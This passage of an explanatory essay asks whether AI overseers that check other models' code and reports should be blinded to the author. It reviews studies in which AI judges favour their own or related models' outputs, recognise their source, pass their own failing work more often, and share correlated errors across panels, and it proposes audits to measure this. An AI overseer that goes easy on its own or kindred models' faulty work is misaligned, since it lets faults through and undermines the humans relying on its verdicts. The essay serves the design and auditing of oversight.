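Roytburg and colleagues' control gives a rough upper limit on how much either method could help. If disguising the answers made each judge treat its own exactly like another model's, Llama 3.3 70B would choose its own wrong answers on MMLU about 42% of the time instead of 65%. Llama 4 Scout would do so on the reading questions about 29% of the time instead of 35%. Both judges would still make most of their harmful choices, because those choices don't depend on who wrote the answer.

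The limit will vary with the task, because judges have more room to reward style when they compare open-ended answers than when they check something definite. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resist corrections to their own drafts when a program has verified that the corrections are right, and found little or no self-preference.

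To deal with shared mistakes, Kovač would have to change the judge rather than the text. Mahbub and Feng recommend having several other models judge a model's answers by majority vote. This helps only if the other models make different mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family and models that behaved like them. If every model on Kovač's panel wrongly diagnoses a leak, the panel will vote against the answer that correctly diagnoses a sensor fault.

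## Should AI overseers be kept from knowing whose output they are checking?

An AI overseer is an AI judge whose verdict determines what happens to another system's work, such as whether a change to a program goes live or goes back for correction. Suppose Marta Kovač's college maintains its leak-detection software with AI agents, some built on Claude and some on GPT. A separate copy of Claude, the overseer, approves or rejects each change. Kovač has to decide whether to tell the overseer which model wrote the change.

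Her main worry is faulty changes that get through. Suppose the overseer approves 30% of faulty changes when it is sure that Claude wrote them, and 10% of equally faulty ones when it is sure that GPT did. With names attached, the gap is 20 percentage points. Without names, the gap depends on how well the overseer can tell the two apart. If each model writes half of the changes, the formula for partly guessed sources gives:

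| Accuracy of the overseer's clues | Gap if it acts on the probability | Gap if it acts on a firm guess |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 98% | 18.4 points | 19.2 points |

The best model reached 58% balanced accuracy when asked whether it had written a short Python solution. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab 98% of the time for prose from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That question was open-ended, and choosing between two labs should be no harder.

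At 58%, hiding the source is worthwhile because it removes at least 84% of the gap. At 98%, it removes at most 8%, so Kovač needs another remedy. The same overseer could be near 58% for a ten-line function and near 98% for a long written report.

### What hiding the source can fix

Deleting a name takes almost no effort, and it prevents effects that are hard to correct in any other way, because the size and even the direction of a label's effect can change with the judge and the topic. Saraf and colleagues recommend blind evaluation for this reason. Reading the overseer's explanations can't replace blinding, because judges almost never mention the labels that sway them, as *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) confirms.

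Blinding works best when the judge reacts only to the label. The story ingredients that Chae and colleagues used came close to this case, because their wording didn't reveal which model had chosen them. Without labels, the judges showed no general preference for their own selections. That result excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, and it adjusts for some models making better selections. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection half the time, against 10% by chance, so the selections contained clues that the judges apparently didn't use.

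Hiding names can fail to reduce bias when the text is ordinary. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to 200 questions from doctors, once with the models' names shown and once with them hidden. When names were hidden, judges placed their own answers 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did. When names were shown, the gap was 1.15 positions. This bias is substantial in a list of eight, and hiding the names made it slightly worse.

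The judges may have recognized their own answers anyway, or they may have liked the content and style without recognizing the answers as their own. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but Kovač would have the same problem either way.

Khullar and colleagues found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears in their own previous turn of a conversation. Blinding an AI overseer therefore means opening a new conversation for each check, as well as deleting names from the code, logs and commit messages.

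### What the overseer loses

Knowing who wrote a text can help an overseer decide where to look for faults. In tests by Desai and colleagues, models associated Google's news articles with invented sources and quotations. An overseer that knows Gemini wrote an article therefore has a reason to look up every quotation in it.

Kovač can keep most of this benefit without revealing the name by telling the overseer to look up every quotation in every article. If Gemini writes only a fifth of the articles, that means about five times as many look-ups. The extra work may be small for a web search but large for a test that occupies a pumping station for a day, and in the second case the name is worth revealing. But a record of a model's faults goes out of date when the lab releases a new one. By the earlier calculation, knowing the name makes verdicts more accurate only if the overseer exaggerates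 the true difference between sources by less than a factor of two.

Overseers may also need to know things about the author that have nothing to do with reputation. In Google's experiment with anonymous code review, reviewers could press a button to reveal who had written a change. Murphy-Hill and colleagues logged its use in 47 of 5,159 reports. Reviewers gave 53 explanations for pressing it. In ten they said they needed more context, and in seven that they had to check whether the author had permission to make the change. One reviewer could see that somebody had added themselves to a list of code owners, but the anonymizing extension had hidden the person's name.

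An AI overseer also needs to know what an agent is allowed to do, because an edit that is harmless when one agent makes it may break the rules when another does. Kovač can tell the overseer the agent's role and permissions without naming the model.

The more serious objection is that blinding gives false assurance if the overseer can still tell where a text came from. If Kovač reports that the college's oversight is blind, her colleagues may stop looking for bias. Experience with human reviewers is a poor guide here. At the three computer science conferences in 2016, reviewers named an author in 17% of reviews, so blinding could remove most of the effect of a name. An overseer that can identify the lab behind 98% of texts is in nearly the same position as a reviewer who can see the authors' names.

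It still makes sense to hide the model's name by default, because doing so takes little effort and sometimes helps, as long as nobody treats it as proof of fairness. Kovač should keep the names in her own records, as a journal editor does, so that she can count the overseer's mistakes separately for each model.

### Using a judge from another lab

Journals and conferences avoid sending papers to an author's close colleagues. The chair of PLDI 2016 also checked the conflicts of interest that authors had declared. According to Le Goues and colleagues, the chair used a script to email committee members the names of authors they might have a conflict with, mixed with random names, and asked them to pick out the real conflicts.

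The equivalent for Kovač is to have another lab's model check Claude's work. She has more reason to do this than a journal does, because a journal's reviewers have separate minds, even if they are the writer's friends or think alike. A copy of Claude checking Claude's code has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so whatever misled the writer will probably mislead the overseer too.

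A different lab's name on the judge doesn't guarantee different mistakes, however. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark answers by other models to 8,707 hard exam questions. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge. The researchers also measured how alike any two models were, using a formula of this form:

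similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a refined version that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each option.

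Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is fair, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after controlling for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

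A judge without an answer key will pass a mistake that it would have made itself, and hiding the source can't prevent this. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the current overlap is unknown, but the trend makes it less likely that a strong judge from another developer would avoid shared errors.

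Two labs' models can also be related through their training. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained small "student" models on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students. Their score compares two judges' verdicts on the same student. If GPT-4o gave its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gave that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above the average of 50. The table shows the average excess for students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

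| Relation between the judge and the student's teacher | Excess for the related student |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The excess was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students. Where it did appear, recognition doesn't seem to explain it. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to pick out their students' answers, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A judge can therefore favour its students' answers even when it can't identify them. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the excess for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so the judges were probably responding to habits the students had picked up from their teachers.

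This matters for Kovač because Kimi K3's developer probably trained it on Claude's outputs, which would make it a doubtful choice as an independent check on Claude. A conference can ask its authors who their colleagues are, but labs rarely publish whose outputs they trained on, so Kovač has to measure conflicts because she can't draw up a reliable list of them.

### Several judges

A panel should help if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how different they really are. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

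effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

On the main set of 1,000 items, φ was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, three judges would be equivalent to 1.7. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, about as often as its best member (71.8%). Nine independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall relative to independent judges.

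People often disagree about items of this kind, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. But the judges' errors were still correlated when Kohli had them choose the better of two answers, and the nine judges were again worth about two votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also warns that a panel whose judges make overlapping errors provides less information than its size suggests.

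Panels did better in earlier work. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. The two findings are compatible, because a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. If Kovač has enough checked examples to know which judge is best, she should use that judge. If she doesn't, using three judges from different labs protects her against relying on a bad one, and using nine would mostly add expense.

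She should also balance the panel across model families. In *Who Judges Matters*, models from four open-weight families judged one another's answers, and 18.5% of the results changed when the panel was not an equal mix of families.

### Checking against known answers

An automated test gives the same result whoever wrote the code. Where such a test exists, Kovač should run it rather than ask a model for an opinion. If her software has to detect last winter's burst main, for example, she can run it on the recorded pressures and see whether it does.

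Models can favour their own output even when they have an objective standard to apply. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked AI judges whether work met requirements that a program could verify, such as containing no commas or passing a particular test. On programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts overall were right. Most other judges were also more lenient towards their own failures, though by much less, and on the simpler writing instructions only two of twelve clearly were. Using a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias on those instructions but didn't eliminate it.

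The figure of 20 probably overstates GPT-5's favouritism. A strong model fails fewer tests, and its remaining failures may be so subtle that any judge would miss them. Testing this would require checking how often other judges passed the same failures.

Showing the judge the right answer helps more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models very hard exam questions with the correct answers and asked whether another model's replies matched them. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure is somewhat inflated, because for 553 of the 600 questions the researchers treated the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth. The share of errors that were wrong approvals, the kind an overseer should especially avoid, also differed by up to 56 percentage points between judges.

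Much of the work that needs oversight can't be checked against a known answer. Kovač has no test for whether a report to the town council describes the risks fairly, so she will still need a judge for that.

### A blind verdict first, then the name

Kovač can hide the source at first and reveal it later. ASE 2016 showed reviewers the authors' names as soon as they had submitted a first review. Its chairs told Le Goues and colleagues that in a couple of cases the names helped reviewers understand what a paper contributed. PLDI's chair revealed names before the decision only on request and when a reviewer couldn't assess the paper without them, which was extremely rare. For code review, Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend both a button that reveals the author in an emergency and disclosure once the review is over.

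In an AI version, the overseer could give a verdict without seeing the model's name, and Kovač's system would store it. A second check would then add the name and a list of the model's known faults. This check could overturn an approval only by pointing to a specific defect in the work, such as a quotation that doesn't exist, and it could not overturn a rejection because the model has a good reputation. NASA's rule that a team's record can't raise its proposal's rating serves the same purpose.

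This is an extrapolation from human review, where the evidence is a few chairs' impressions rather than an experiment. The method should suit AI better in one respect, because Kovač can run the second check in a new conversation with no trace of the first, while a person can't forget an opinion they had already formed when the name appears. She can also submit the same change twice, with and without the name, and compare the verdicts. Uchida needed separate groups of human reviewers to make that comparison.

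### Auditing an overseer

Kovač should measure what her overseer does before relying on any of these arrangements. To do this, she needs changes she already knows to be sound or faulty from each model the overseer will check.

A first test can have the overseer judge each change several times, in new conversations, with the author's true name, a false name and no name. Chae and colleagues used a similar design, which separates the effect of the label from the effect of the work. If the overseer approves the same faulty change more often when Claude's name is on it, the difference is the bias that hiding the name will remove.

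Next, in separate conversations, she can ask the overseer which model wrote each unlabelled change. She should count the answers separately for each source, because an overseer that always answers "Claude" would be right about every change Claude wrote. The share of Claude's changes that the overseer attributes to Claude, minus the share of GPT's changes that it attributes to Claude, estimates how much of the label effect would remain after blinding if the overseer treats its guesses as certain.

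That number isn't enough on its own. Li and colleagues' judges favoured students they couldn't recognize, while Chae and colleagues' judges ignored clues that a classifier could detect. So the most important part of the audit is to compare the overseer's mistakes on unlabelled work across the true sources, especially how often it approves faulty changes from each model.

*Who Judges Matters* shows that a simple comparison of this kind can badly mislead. The Qwen judge gave answers from its own family 62% of the available points and other families' answers 46%, while the Yi judge gave its own family and the others about 50% each, which makes only the Qwen judge look biased. But the other judges gave Qwen's answers 54% and Yi's 42%, so both judges favoured their own family, scoring its answers about 8 percentage points higher than the other judges did.

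The same correction works for faulty changes. Suppose the overseer approves 18% of Claude's faulty changes and 8% of GPT's, while a judge from a third lab approves 14% and 7% of the same changes. Claude's faults were evidently harder to spot, which accounts for 7 points of the overseer's 10-point gap. The other 3 points are the overseer's favouritism, provided the third judge is not related to Claude or GPT.

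Detecting small differences takes many examples. If the overseer approves about 10% of faulty changes, testing it on 400 from each source will measure the gap between them only to within about 4 percentage points. The examples should also include work the agents have just produced in normal use. Khullar and colleagues warn that testing overseers on a fixed set of examples can overstate how reliably they check their own fresh output.

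If the audit finds that labels change the verdicts, Kovač should keep them hidden. If the judge's mistakes differ by source even without labels, she should change the judge or correct its scores. In a test by Li and colleagues on answers that people had already judged, GPT-4 favoured models trained on its outputs. Paraphrasing the answers barely changed the gap in its errors, which went from 17.8 points to 18.7. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of labelled examples reduced the gap to 7.3.
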